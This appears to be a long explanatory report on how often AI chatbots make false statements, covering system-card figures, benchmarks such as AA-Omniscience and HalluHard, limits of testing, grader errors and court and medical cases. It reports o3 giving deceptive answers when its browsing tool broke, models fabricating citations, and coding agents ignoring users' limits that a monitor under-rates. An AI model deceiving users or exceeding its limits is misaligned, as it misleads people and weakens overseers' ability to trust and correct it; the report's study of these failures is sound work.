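| 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant | Medicine, law and finance | 52.5% fewer false claims |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant | Flagged conversations | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 | Flagged conversations | Slightly fewer errors |
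| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagged conversations | Substantially fewer errors |

Numbers from different rows are not directly comparable. The December 2025 figures come from the website Aigazine, which reported on OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2. In that card, GPT-5 Thinking had a claim error rate of 1.1%, down from the 4.5% OpenAI gave at the model's release four months earlier. But the share of its responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI often retests older models in newer snapshots, which could explain a small difference but is unlikely to explain one measure falling by three-quarters while the other rose by half. The prompts or the grading had probably changed.

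Comparing rates across the two cards therefore exaggerates progress. The drop from o3's 12.7% in the first card to GPT-5.2's 0.8% in the later one looks like a sixteenfold improvement. Multiplying the ratios within each card gives (4.5/12.7) × (0.8/1.1) = 0.26, or about a fourfold improvement, though this assumes that both tests would give similar ratios. The rate also did not fall with every release, as GPT-5.1 Thinking made false claims 1.5% of the time on the later test, more often than GPT-5 Thinking.

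One much lower figure for GPT-6 Astra probably measures false claims about the model's own capabilities, such as a chatbot saying it can send an email when it can't, rather than errors such as wrong birthdays. OpenAI's launch page gives 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark", which it lists under alignment. The accompanying text describes a threefold drop in inaccurate statements about the model's own capabilities, and the two percentages have almost exactly that ratio.

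Astra's figure also changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and later returned to 4.2%, as Forlini found by comparing archived copies of the page. OpenAI said that results vary by a few percentage points depending on the snapshot and the test run, which is a lot for a rate this low. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card does not give the number of test items.

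### What AA-Omniscience found

An outside firm that gives every model the same test avoids some of these problems. Jackson and colleagues built AA-Omniscience from 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that have become too easy to distinguish between models. The firm says each model answers every question once, without tools.

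The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led when the test came out in November 2025, but even the best models scored just above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on the harder version.

The table gives results from October and November 2026. Entries marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published scores and are approximate.

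| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Guess rate | Error rate | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 57%* | 12%* | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5%* | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65%* | 50% | 17%* | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2%* | 46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 65–79%* | 59% | 12–21%* | – |

The Gemini and Opus figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The GPT-6.2 Astra figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which ranks Astra second in accuracy, behind Fable 5.2. Astra's accuracy is therefore between Opus 5.5's 65% and Fable 5.2's 79%.

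Guess rates range from 4% to 59%, and Fable 5.2, the model with the most knowledge, is near the top. It guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, but there are few of those, so only about 12% of all its answers are wrong. The best choice of model again depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a wrong answer loses less than about three times what a right one earns, Fable 5.2 does best among the models whose accuracy is known. Carbon leads above that, and Argon overtakes it when the penalty reaches roughly four times. A low guess rate is weak evidence of knowledge, since the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

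Gemini 4 Carbon's two published guess rates are both correct because they apply to different effort settings. On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis measured 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. At high effort, there were about 1,300 questions that Carbon did not answer correctly, enough that chance alone would move its rate by less than two percentage points in most runs. The difference is therefore probably real, and a quoted guess rate should include the effort setting.

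Gemini 4 Argon also has two rates, both at high effort but from different versions of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 15% in September, before the new version, and the October figure was 4%. Removing easy questions cannot fully explain the drop, because the guess rate ignores questions that a model gets right. Either the new version also dropped many questions that Argon got wrong, or the grading or the model changed. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly moved, from 51% to 50%.

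Public tests can lose their value if models learn the answers. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, the average net score on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points, which suggests that memorization has not inflated the public scores much so far.

AA-Omniscience also counts toward the firm's general Intelligence Index, which developers quote in their announcements. Accuracy has a weight of 10% and the guess rate 5%, so the two parts contribute

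S = 10c + 5(1 − i/(1 − c)),

where c and i are the shares of all questions that a model answers correctly and incorrectly. Suppose a model has c = 0.6 and i = 0.05, and answers a few more questions with a probability q of being right. For each such question, S changes in proportion to

10q − 5[(1 − q)/(1 − c) + iq/(1 − c)²] = 20.9q − 12.5.

On at least one prominent ranking, guessing now raises a model's expected score only if the guess has more than about a 0.6 probability of being correct. This gives developers a reason to train models to abstain when they are less certain.

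### What made the rates fall?

Search lowered o3's claim error rate on FActScore biographies from 24.2% to 5.7%. The changes between o3 and gpt-5-thinking had a larger effect, since gpt-5-thinking's rate was 3.7% without search. With search, it was 1.0%. But o3's rate without search was unusually high. GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason before answering, had a rate of 5.6% without search, and it did slightly better than gpt-5-thinking on LongFact. Much of GPT-5's improvement without search therefore came from fixing a weakness that OpenAI's first reasoning models had introduced.

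The effect of reasoning is harder to isolate. On prompts resembling ChatGPT traffic, gpt-5-thinking made false claims about half as often as gpt-5-main, but the two are different models with different predecessors. o3 reasons at length, yet it made more false claims than GPT-4o. How a model has learned to respond when it is unsure probably matters more than whether it reasons at length.

Model size seems to affect accuracy less than one might expect, at least in long answers. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of SimpleQA questions right, compared with 55% for gpt-5-thinking, but both got 3.7% of claims wrong in the biographies they wrote without search. The smaller model may simply have left out details it did not know. On the flagged conversations, however, OpenAI found that larger GPT-5.6 models tended to make fewer errors.

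AA-Omniscience tests models without search, so its results can roughly separate the effect of greater knowledge from that of more abstention. On the older version, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a guess rate of nearly 90%, so it answered about 39% of all questions wrongly. GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63% and a guess rate of 51%, or about 19% wrong. If Astra had kept GPT-5.5's guess rate, its error rate would have been about 33%. Roughly 6 points of the 20-point fall therefore came from knowing more and 14 from guessing less.

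Google's models show the effect of abstention even more clearly. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 54% of questions right and about 40% wrong. On the same version of the test, Gemini 4 Argon got 50% right and about 8% wrong. Greater knowledge cannot explain the drop in wrong answers, since accuracy also fell.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of testing, because no pair of models differs only in whether its developer trained it on test feedback. The closest evidence comes from failures OpenAI found in earlier models and then trained GPT-5 to avoid. When the browsing tool was broken, OpenAI classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, but only 11% of gpt-5-thinking's. When images were missing, the rates were 87% and 9%. On AbstentionBench, the public collection of unanswerable questions, the rate of proper abstention rose only from 44% to 53%. Targeted training apparently works well on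 the failures developers have found, but carries over less well to others.

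## Why does testing not find or remove every error?

A developer can only train a model to avoid failures that someone has found. Even a large test covers a tiny share of what users will ask, so a model can pass it without error and still make thousands of mistakes in use.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a model answers n randomly chosen questions without an error. If its true error rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

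p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Answers without an error (n) | Error rate the test cannot rule out | Errors this allows in 10 million answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

The true error rate may be far below the upper bound, but showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 answers with no errors. A single error among 3,000 answers raises the upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

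Even a perfect score on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions would only rule out error rates above 0.07%. Current models make many errors on such tests, so this bound matters most for rare and serious mistakes, such as a tenfold error in a drug dose. The bound also holds only if the answers are independent. A test that asks 100 questions about each of 30 drugs has 3,000 answers but provides little evidence about any other drug.

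### Correcting the errors that a test finds

For arbitrary facts, correcting one error rarely helps with others. Teaching a model Adam Kalai's birthday gives it no information about anyone else's. Suppose users ask about a million obscure facts, all equally often, and the model gets 5% of them wrong. A test of 4,000 of these facts would reveal about 200 errors. If the developer corrects all 200, the model will make no errors when the same test is repeated, but its error rate across the million facts will fall only from 5% to 4.98%, because 49,800 of the 50,000 errors remain.

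Some failures share a cause, so correcting one can prevent others. A model that learns to report a broken search tool can do so whatever the user has asked, and one that learns to abstain when uncertain can avoid errors on facts that nobody tested. Abstaining helps only to the extent that the model can detect its own uncertainty. Correction can also do harm. Gekhman and colleagues found that teaching a model new facts made it hallucinate more about others.

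### Questions a model gets right only most of the time

In many tests, a model answers each question only once. This gives an estimate of the average error rate but misses most of the questions that the model sometimes gets wrong. If a model has a 2% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions wrong, one run will show about 20 errors. If a developer corrects only those answers, the model still has a 2% chance of getting each of the other 980 or so questions wrong.

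Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this kind of inconsistency in *Humanity's First Exam* by repeatedly giving 18 models 544 simple prompts, arranged in groups of four closely related tasks. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

The five best models answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. They scored 100% when one correct answer in several tries was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated runs and all the variants in a group. The gap between these two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across all 18 models.

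In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. The test counts a whole group of answers as failed if any one of them is wrong, so the share of individual answers that were wrong was much smaller than 7.6%. Rojas's conclusion that the best model still gets about one in thirteen easy questions wrong therefore overstates the error rate.

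These scores do not estimate how often chatbots make errors in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and they wanted failures that would look absurd. Visual tasks also produced 73% of the wrong answers, so most of the errors were not failures to recall a fact. The exam does show that a model can sometimes fail at a task it is able to do. This matters for software that uses a model many times in a row. If each step is 97% accurate and errors are independent, a 20-step process would finish without a mistake only 54% of the time.

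### Better claims in longer answers

If a model's answers get longer, the share of answers containing an error may not fall even when each claim is more likely to be correct. If a model makes 20 independent claims per answer and each has a 1% chance of being false, about 18% of its answers contain at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰). A newer model with half the claim error rate that makes 40 claims per answer also has an error in about 18% of its answers (1 − 0.995⁴⁰). The newer model gives about twice as much correct information, but someone who relies on the whole answer, for example to plan a treatment, is just as likely to be misled.

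OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on conversations users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the gap between the two figures to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

Taken literally, the 23% figure is possible only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct. OpenAI may instead mean that the claim error rate fell by 23%. GPT-5.5 would then have had to make about a quarter more claims per response to produce the 3% figure (0.97/0.77 = 1.26), which is plausible. Even the 3% may partly reflect the advantage that flagged conversations give newer models, although the blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, expects this advantage to be small.

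The same arithmetic fits the figures Aigazine reported for GPT-5.2 Thinking. If 0.8% of claims are false and the errors are independent, about 5.8% of answers with seven or eight claims would contain an error, which matches the share of responses in which OpenAI found a major error.

### A test built from obscure questions

GPT-5's reasoning version made false claims about 1% of the time on LongFact, which asks about well-documented subjects. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, designed a much harder test of long answers and published it in February 2026. It has 950 starting questions:

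- 250 legal questions, mostly from an existing collection, with 50 that a language model modelled on past bar exams.
- 250 research questions based on papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers have 5–30 citations and half have more than 1,000.
- 250 medical questions based on published clinical guidelines.
- 200 programming questions about Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

Another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation has three turns. Every prompt in the first three fields includes an instruction to cite a source for factual claims. To limit costs, the team graded up to five claims per answer from 100 conversations in each of those fields.

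The grader, a version of GPT-5-mini, searches for the cited source and reads its full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist as cited or does not support the claim. For example, one model cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA but said the test covered "time-sensitive knowledge", although its questions are meant to have answers that do not change. For code, the grader checks for invented packages, functions and function arguments, and counts the whole answer as a hallucination if it finds even one.

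The rates below for law, research and medicine are therefore shares of claims, while the rate for code is a share of answers. The average combines both kinds of rate.

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5-thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% | 46.0% | 46.9% |
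| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.1% | 87.3% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.9% | 83.8% |
| Code | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% | 31.7% | 41.2% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% | 61.9% | 64.8% |

Search roughly halved Claude's average hallucination rate, but the rates for GPT-5.2-thinking in law and Claude in programming rose slightly, which could be chance. On research questions, search mostly fixed the references. With search, only 6.4% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims had a faulty reference, but the cited source did not support 51.6% of them. For Claude, the figures were 7.0% and 29.5%. Fan and colleagues suggest that Claude did better because it cited more encyclopedia-style pages, while GPT more often cited papers, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found.

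These rates don't mean that most of what the models wrote was false, because in the legal questions a real case with the wrong year or page number counts as a hallucination, and so does a claim that its source only partly supports. The test also focuses on details that appear on few web pages. GPT-5-thinking had a claim error rate of about 1% on LongFact and 87.3% on these research questions, so a result depends strongly on which questions are asked and what counts as an error.

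More reasoning did not reliably help. In law, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, rose to 33.5% at medium and fell to 25.7% at high. Claude's stayed at about 45% throughout. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also had little effect. Raising it from zero to one for Claude changed the average rate only from 60.0% to 59.6%.

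#### Errors that carry over into later answers

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose with each turn of the conversation, which a test with only one question would miss. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the models' input. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of the 166 wrong references from its first answers (20%), while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

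Repetition may not explain the whole increase, because the simulated user also asked for more specific details as the conversation went on. In programming, the rate fell with each turn. Those conversations typically moved from a broad request to fixing a particular function, which gave the model fewer chances to make things up.

#### Obscure things and invented things

The team also asked 350 short questions, some about real but obscure works and others about works that do not exist. One was about the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar. Another was about which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian* by Aisha K. Belmonte, a work the team had made up. Models tended to abstain when asked about the invented works but guess about the obscure ones.

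Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure work leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to make an answer seem possible, while an invented one usually leaves none. This fits Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can suppress Claude's default of declining to answer, even when Claude cannot recall the fact. A developer who uses only invented names to test whether a model declines to answer could therefore greatly underestimate how often it guesses about real ones.

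### When the grader is wrong

Two postgraduate students spent around ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten of the answers to research questions. HalluHard's grader agreed with their joint verdict on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of judgments about whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of those judgments, so some cases were unclear even to people who had read the papers.

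SAFE, an older automated grader that uses only the short excerpts a search engine returns, matched the students on 81.8% of the judgments about content. An excerpt can omit the sentence that supports a true claim or make a false one look correct. The sample was small, and HalluHard's grader matched the students on only about seven more claims than SAFE did. All ten answers came from one field, so HalluHard's grader may do better or worse on legal or medical claims.

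Grading errors matter more when the true error rate is low. Let e be the true claim error rate, a the share of true claims that the grader marks false, and b the share of false claims that it accepts. The measured rate is then

m = e(1 − b) + a(1 − e).

Suppose a and b are both 12%, roughly HalluHard's rate of disagreement with the students.

| True error rate | Measured error rate |
| --- | --- |
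| 1% | 12.8% |
| 10% | 19.6% |
| 30% | 34.8% |
| 60% | 57.6% |

A grader like this can distinguish a model with a rate of 60% from one with a rate of 30%, so HalluHard's main comparisons still hold. It would be useless for measuring a rate near 1%, because almost all the errors it reported would be grading mistakes.

OpenAI measures a claim error rate of 0.8%, so its grader can be marking at most about 0.8% of true claims as false. But the low rate does not limit how many false claims the grader misses. If it missed half of them, the true error rate could be up to 1.6%. A very low measured rate therefore needs separate evidence of how many errors the grader catches.

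### Saturated and leaked tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking scores 95.1% on SimpleQA with web search, and that about 3% of the test's questions or answers are faulty. More than half of the model's apparent errors could therefore be errors in the test. In OpenAI's chart of LongFact and FActScore results with search, GPT-5-thinking and another model are within 0.1 percentage points of each other on all three sets of questions.

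When models score near the top of a test, developers write a harder one. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and other contributors introduced Humanity's Last Exam in *Nature* because models were scoring above 90% on older tests (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026)). By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 65% on it with tools, according to OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra. But a harder exam does not show whether a model makes mistakes on easy questions, and a test on which models already score near the top would have to be much larger to show whether rare errors have become rarer.

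Test questions can also leak into the training text, where a model may learn the answers. A computer security test shows how large the effect might be. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Because those flaws were already public, OpenAI built another version from flaws of the previous three months, on which the models scored 39.0% and 5.5%. The recent flaws may also be harder to exploit, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

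Leakage does not affect every test this much. On AA-Omniscience, models scored about the same on published and private questions. Kelly's team published only about a fifth of the prompts in Humanity's First Exam. Google DeepMind has also tried a technical safeguard. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents cryptographically secure environments as a way to build trust in proprietary tests. These environments can keep the questions from the developer and the model from the tester, but they can't make the questions resemble the ones users ask.

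### Differences between the test and ordinary use

Suppose a model gets 1% of common questions and 30% of obscure ones wrong. If obscure questions make up 5% of a test, the measured error rate is 2.45%. Users who ask obscure questions 20% of the time would see an error rate of 6.8% from the same model. Even when a test matches overall use, its average can therefore be far below the error rate that a historian or a specialist lawyer sees.

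OpenAI tries to avoid this problem by having new models respond to recent ChatGPT conversations. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI warns that both the conversations and its own processing change over time, and that it is difficult to reconstruct the full context of real use. GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details to protect users' privacy produced false alarms. If the process replaced a name in the conversation, for example, the grader could mistake a faithful answer for an invented one.

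The settings in which a model is tested and used may also differ. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a research environment or through the interface for outside developers, and notes that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly because it has different instructions and tools. Changes to the surrounding software can have a much larger effect. Forlini reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models handle unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful set of tools and 63% with the test's standard set.

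Some published scores come from a version that customers cannot use. For a time, OpenAI's launch page listed GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the newer version of ExploitBench as 11.5% instead of 5.5%. The company told Forlini that the higher figure came from a reasoning level it does not sell. Developers also make mistakes when they set up tests. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores nineteen days after the release because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

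### Publishing the best of several scores

Choosing a model by its test score makes that score too optimistic. Suppose a developer tests ten snapshots on 1,000 questions each, and all ten have a true error rate of 5%. If the results vary independently, the lowest measured error rate will be 3.9% on average, purely by chance. The developer picks that snapshot and publishes 3.9%, but users get a model with an error rate of 5%. Testing the chosen snapshot again on new questions would remove the bias.

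The same thing happens when a company tries several settings and reports the best result. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, the Stanford researchers who criticized the Astra card, told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". They did not show that OpenAI had done this. In 2025 Meta denied inflating its Llama 4 model's scores by testing an internal version instead of the released one. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

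Changes in the published results of OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark show why outsiders need details about the test. Astra's published rate temporarily dropped by 2.2 percentage points. At the same time, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%, and it later returned to 12.2%. OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so that the figures on the page reflected its best estimate of the available models' performance.

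Chance could explain Astra's change, depending on the undisclosed number of test items. With 500 items in each run, chance would normally produce a difference of up to about 2.2 points. With 5,000, it would be very unlikely to produce a difference that large. The two models' rates fell and rose together, which suggests a change in the setup or grading. The benchmark probably covers only false claims about the model's own capabilities, so the episode is better evidence about OpenAI's reporting than about how often Astra gets facts wrong.

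### Monitoring after release

Developers can keep looking for errors once people are using a model. An error that occurs once in 100,000 answers would probably not appear in a test of 3,000, but it should occur about 100 times in 10 million real answers. Monitoring also covers the questions people actually ask, with the product's real settings. Developers can also turn users' reports into new tests, as OpenAI did. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat the errors users had flagged. This could be because the model was trained on users' reports or because it improved generally.

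Users can report only the errors they notice. Someone who asks what PGGB stands for probably does not know, and has no reason to doubt a false answer such as "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Developers are therefore more likely to hear about errors on familiar subjects than on obscure ones, where models do worst.

Automatic graders can check answers without waiting for a complaint, but when errors are rare, most of the answers they flag can be correct. Suppose 10,000 of 10 million answers contain an error. A grader that catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct answers would flag 9,000 errors and 99,900 correct answers. People would have to review about twelve flagged answers for each error they found.

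A monitor may also miss problems that its instructions do not describe. OpenAI tested a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by AI coding agents, such as ignoring a user's limits on what they may change. OpenAI removed the description of one type of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions and checked how the monitor rated examples of that type. OpenAI reports that the monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases as at least moderate, but rated fewer than half of them as serious, and its staff mainly review cases rated serious. A monitor for false statements might do better or worse, but it would also have to recognize errors that its designers had not anticipated.

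Developers can see little of how some people use their models. OpenAI lets certain business customers choose not to have their data retained, so it cannot check those conversations for mistakes later. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, usually cannot see what people do with their own copies. Even when monitoring finds an error, the developer can correct it only after someone has read the answer and perhaps acted on it.

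## How often do false statements reach professional work?

Courts keep the best public record of people acting on a chatbot's false answers. Opposing lawyers have good reason to look up every case a filing cites, and judges who find that a cited case does not exist often say so in a public decision. Medicine, consulting and science have no comparable record, so the evidence there comes from experiments, press reports and audits of published papers.

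### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because it came too late. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer at the firm representing Mata, used ChatGPT to research the response. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the response after checking its style but none of the cases it cited.

Avianca's lawyers could not find most of those cases, and neither could the court. Judge P. Kevin Castel found in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) that Schwartz had searched for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. Schwartz had assumed that ChatGPT was using a source he could not access. When the court ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also made up. The *Varghese* excerpt starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into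 another man's complaint about an overbooked flight.

Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's lawyers raised it.

### What the legal database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags decisions. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

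Charlotin's list includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. An accusation from the other side is not enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions that discuss suspected AI use without confirming it. The list is not meant to cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court.

Figures from the database go out of date quickly. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026, and a blog post, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), recorded 1,545 on 4 June, an increase of five a day. Press reports in June gave a total of 1,598, which is plausible because the database would have reached that number around 15 June at the same rate. The total is now more than 700 cases higher.

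The total also includes many people who represented themselves, so it is not the number of lawyers punished. The list held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American, when Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded it on 12 October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American entries, and lawyers appeared in 587. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Judges make these mistakes too. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), updated with figures from April 2026, counts 16 judges among 1,345 incidents worldwide.

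Other trackers use looser definitions. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) attributes 64 of 100 British entries to people representing themselves and 18 to lawyers, though it includes suspected and disputed cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had invented. In another, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a tear-jerking victim's statement that would achieve the highest sentence. The count therefore includes serious misuse of AI as well as hallucination.

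### From invented cases to misquoted ones

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the errors in American filings into five kinds. The last column below gives the minimum check needed to catch each kind.

| Error | Example from a court filing or the team's test | Check needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The case does not exist | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" | Search for the case |
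| The name and reference number belong to different cases | A Pennsylvania case name with the number of a New York decision | Look up the number and compare names |
| The page number is wrong | Page 511 instead of 514 | Open the cited page |
| The quotation is not in the case | A sentence about courts' power "to police themselves", attributed to a 1991 Supreme Court decision | Search the full text |
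| The case does not support the claim | A Pennsylvania decision cited for a rule about defamatory words that it never discusses | Read and understand the decision |

One filing can contain several kinds of error. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten items of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. Courts probably notice invented cases most often because a failed search exposes them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) also warns of AI-written arguments that quietly hurt the client. Every citation in such an argument could be correct, so the error might never appear in a database like Charlotin's.

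The consequences range from a warning to dismissal of the case. In 2023 a county court in Maine dismissed the complaint of someone who had cited two invented cases, and awarded the other side its costs. Among the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 158 with a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, in an Oregon case. These amounts include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports a possible record in what seems to be the same Oregon case.

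Of the 587 entries, 116 include a professional sanction. Colorado suspended one lawyer for a year and a day, with all but 90 days on probation, after he failed to report the false citations and blamed an intern. As in *Mata*, lying about the error made the penalty worse. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined another lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming.

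The database provides little evidence about which products cause the most errors. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed hallucinated material had most often used chatbots. But 466 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers list the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". About 57 of the others mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may lead only because more people use it.

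### Errors in medical notes

Doctors have checked AI-written notes sentence by sentence, which gives a true error rate for the notes tested. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested 18 versions of their own note-writing system, each on 25 transcripts of mock primary-care consultations. For each of the 450 notes, two doctors from a pool of 50 compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

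The transcripts did not support 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, or 1.47%. The doctors classed 84 of these errors as major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The average note had about 29 sentences, so there was almost one major error for every five notes. The notes also left out 286 important sentences from the consultations, more than three times the number of major hallucinations.

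The versions behind this average also differed widely. One version, which extracted facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from them, produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of all those in the study, and 25 of them were major. Another version, with a more detailed template and an instruction to write "unknown" when information was missing, had one major hallucination in 25 notes. An earlier prompt had produced four, but a difference this small could be chance.

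Earlier research estimated that notes written by people contain at least one error and four omissions on average. Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best versions made fewer major errors than that research found in human notes. This is encouraging, but the comparison is rough because different teams marked the two sets of notes.

#### False details planted in a case

In 2025, Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai gave six models 300 short patient cases they had written, each with one made-up detail, such as a laboratory test or a disease that does not exist. According to a summary by the software company Respan, the models accepted or elaborated on the false detail 65.9% of the time on average. A one-line warning in the prompt lowered this rate to 44.2%, but changing the temperature setting did not help. In a 2026 follow-up, GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of cases,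 compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o.

GPT-5 did worse on this test than its predecessor, even though its reasoning version made far fewer false claims than o3 in OpenAI's tests of long answers. Planted details test whether a model challenges what a doctor tells it, which a model can do badly even if it recalls facts well. The 65% applies only to cases that contain a planted falsehood. If one in a hundred real cases included such a detail and GPT-5 behaved as it did in the test, it would be misled in about 0.65% of all cases.

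Hallucination rates are also high in tests of treatment advice. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* compared six single models with a system of cooperating models on decisions about acute stroke. Hallucination rates averaged 33.6% for the single models and 20.6% for the system. The system also left out important information in 24.5% of cases, compared with 38.5% for the single models.

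#### Test errors and patient harm

A major error in one of these studies is an error that could harm a patient. It causes harm only if a doctor misses it and acts on it, and the action then hurts the patient. Suppose, for illustration, that a system makes 19 major errors per 100 notes, that doctors correct 90% of them before signing, and that one in 20 of the remaining errors harms someone. About one note in a thousand would then lead to harm. Asgari and colleagues measured only the first of these three numbers.

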